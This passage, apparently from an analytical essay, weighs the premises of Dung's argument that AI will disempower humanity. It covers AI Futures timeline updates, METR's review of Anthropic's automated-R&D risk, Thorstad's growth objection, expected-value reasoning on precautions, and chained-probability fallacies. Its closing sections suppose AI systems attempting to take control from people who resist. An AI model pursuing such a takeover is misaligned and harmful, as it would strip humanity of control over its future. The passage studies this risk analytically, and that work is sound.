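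The assessment immediately changed the AI Futures forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) take it to mean that AI now speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the probability of such a speed-up was below 4% in even the most aggressive version of their model. When they keep only the simulated futures that match this speed-up, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher becomes February 2027. Simpler extrapolations give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. All the forecasters now think this milestone will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down, and they put the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

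The February date deserves the least weight. A model that gave the observed speed-up less than a 4% chance may have the wrong structure, and keeping only the few runs that matched the speed-up doesn't fix the structure. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the error but couldn't reach strong conclusions. The simpler extrapolations don't have this problem, but some of them also rely on METR's estimate or on Anthropic's own reports.

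### Thorstad's objection to compounding

Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, disputes the kind of growth this requires. The singularity hypothesis holds that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. Thorstad argues that its defenders have not supported their assumptions about growth. Good ideas tend to get harder to find, and the scarcest input limits the speed of any process that needs several.

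Whether progress speeds up depends on how quickly improvements get harder to make. Suppose each improvement lets AI do research 1.5 times as fast, and the first takes a year. If each further improvement takes 1.2 times as much work as the one before, the second takes 9.6 months, the third takes 7.7, and the whole series takes less than five years, however many improvements it includes. If each takes 1.8 times as much work, the second takes about 14 months and the third about 17, so progress slows down even though AI is doing more and more of the research.

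METR's finding that progress has doubled doesn't settle which case is real. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Even a correct one-year forecast wouldn't refute Thorstad, who disputes growth across orders of magnitude.

Thorstad's objection is strong against predictions of superintelligence within a year but weak against Dung, who says explicitly that his capability premise needs no intelligence explosion. A one-time doubling of the pace of progress would still bring a system that was ten years away to within five. This acceleration doesn't mean that today's models are dangerous. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, though it finds it plausible that those models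 had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

### Forecasts that missed in both directions

Many recent forecasts have been too slow, including the biological anchors forecast. According to Mowshowitz, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Some people infer that the remaining forecasts are probably too slow as well.

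The longer record of AI forecasts is less one-sided. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. The AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts in both directions. Its December 2025 model put full automation of coding three to five years later than its earlier model had, largely because the forecasters had come to expect less speed-up from AI before that point. Eleven months later, that speed-up was the quantity they had most clearly underestimated. They judged that progress was at about 65% of the pace in their AI 2027 scenario in April and 70% to 90% in August, and in November they put the AI-driven speed-up five months ahead of the scenario.

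A forecaster who can foresee the direction of the next revision should make that revision now. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved about two years earlier between January and August 2026, but the revision before that had moved it later, so the direction was harder to foresee than it looks. The record of past forecasts is a good reason to distrust anyone who is confident of a late date, but a poor reason to adopt a particular early one. It hardly bears on the fourth link, because the forecasts whose dates have passed were about test scores, coding and research speed, not about AI winning power from people who resist.

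### When a small probability is enough

A defender can make an even weaker claim, that nobody knows which abilities will come next, so nobody can rule out a small probability that the dangerous ones arrive soon. This unpredictability doesn't make an early date likely, but it may justify action because the stakes are so high.

Suppose a safeguard would remove a fraction r of the risk and cost a fraction c of what humanity would lose through disempowerment. On a simple expected-value calculation, it is worth having if the probability of disempowerment is greater than c/r. A safeguard that removes a tenth of the risk at a thousandth of the loss passes if the probability is above 1%. A long pause that removes half the risk but costs 2% of the loss needs a probability above 4%. (These numbers are only illustrations.)

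Someone who accepts a premise like "the probability is at least 1%" should therefore favor some precautions while still expecting humanity to keep control of its future. Dung's conclusion that humanity will be disempowered requires far more support. Lifland and colleagues call for an industry-wide pause, or at least a slower pace, because they think AI research will probably be automated next year. Their dates could be quite wrong without undermining the case for less drastic measures.

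I think... the argument from ignorance has a serious weakness, though.

Being unable to rule out a disaster doesn't show how likely it is, or whether it is more likely than the many others that nobody can rule out. The 1% figure has to come from evidence, such as agents' progress on long tasks or METR's findings at Anthropic. The effects of precautions are also uncertain. For example, a pause that only careful companies observe could let careless ones take the lead.

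### Multiplying the links

Anyone arguing that the near-term premise is true, rather than that it justifies precaution, has to estimate how probable the whole chain is. For example, if each of the five links from loss to near-term power has a probability of 0.8 given that the earlier links hold, the chain has a probability of 0.8^5 ≈ 0.33, so at least one link probably fails.

Starting from measured abilities instead of loss requires fewer assumptions. The defender needs the trend in long software tasks to continue on schedule, to extend to other kinds of work, and to extend to contests with opponents. If each assumption has an 80% chance of holding, given the ones before it, the chance that all three hold is about 51%.

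The multiplication goes wrong if the figures aren't conditional. Suppose someone judges each of the five links separately, without assuming the others, and gives each a probability of 0.8. The probability that all five hold could then be anything from 0 to 80%, depending on how the links are related. They are probably somewhat positively correlated. Suppose there is a 75% chance that AI methods are very general, in which case each link holds with probability 0.95, and a 25% chance that they are narrow, in which case each holds with probability 0.35. Each link still has an overall probability of 0.8, but the probability that all five hold is now 58%, because each link that holds is evidence that the methods are general, which makes the other links more likely to hold.

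Yudkowsky calls ignoring this the multiple-stage fallacy. He says people who break an event into many stages forget to update on the earlier stages having happened, hesitate to give any stage a probability near 1, and overlook other routes to the same result. His example is the statistician Nate Silver, who in 2015 gave Donald Trump, the eventual Republican nominee, about a 2% chance of winning the nomination by multiplying six stages at roughly 50% each.

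Carlsmith's estimate shows how much the second mistake could matter. His six conditional probabilities were 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%, which multiply to about 5%. Adding ten points to each of the first five and raising the last to 100% gives about 13%. Few people can tell a 40% chance from a 50% chance on questions like these, so a chain of cautiously low estimates can easily understate the risk by more than half.

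A chain can mislead in the other direction too. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found that people often judge a detailed story more probable than one of its parts, although it can't be. A scenario with dates and characters, like AI 2027, invites this mistake. If four links each have a probability of 0.95 and one has a probability of 0.1, the average is 0.78, so the story seems about as solid as one with five links at 0.8. But the probability that all five links hold is only 8%. In the disempowerment argument, readers are most likely to overlook the weakness of the fourth link, because the evidence for the others is much better.

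Each objection correctly describes a common error, but neither shows that multiplying is wrong. The remedy is to make each estimate conditional, look for other routes, and work hardest on the step with the least evidence.

### The weakest premise that would carry Dung's conclusion

Dung's capability premise requires much less than most of these forecasts predict. It doesn't depend on falling loss, superintelligence, compounding self-improvement or a date in the 2020s. Even in Lifland's August forecast, which had a long tail, the chance of automated coding by 2070 was 90%, and 2070 is thirty years before Dung's deadline.

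The argument may not need AI that is sure to succeed, as Dung's strong sense of "capable" requires. If each attempt had a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one of twenty independent attempts would succeed is about 88%. Real attempts wouldn't be independent, since a failure would put people on guard. But Dung expects many companies and states to be able to build such systems, so there could be more than one attempt.

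Given the rest of his argument, the weakest premise that would make his conclusion probable is that, early enough before 2100, people will be able to build AI systems whose attempts to take control would probably succeed at least once, and permanently, against the defences that people and their other AI have by then. A defender can hold this premise without making any claim about loss, but needs evidence about how AI performs against opponents who fight back.
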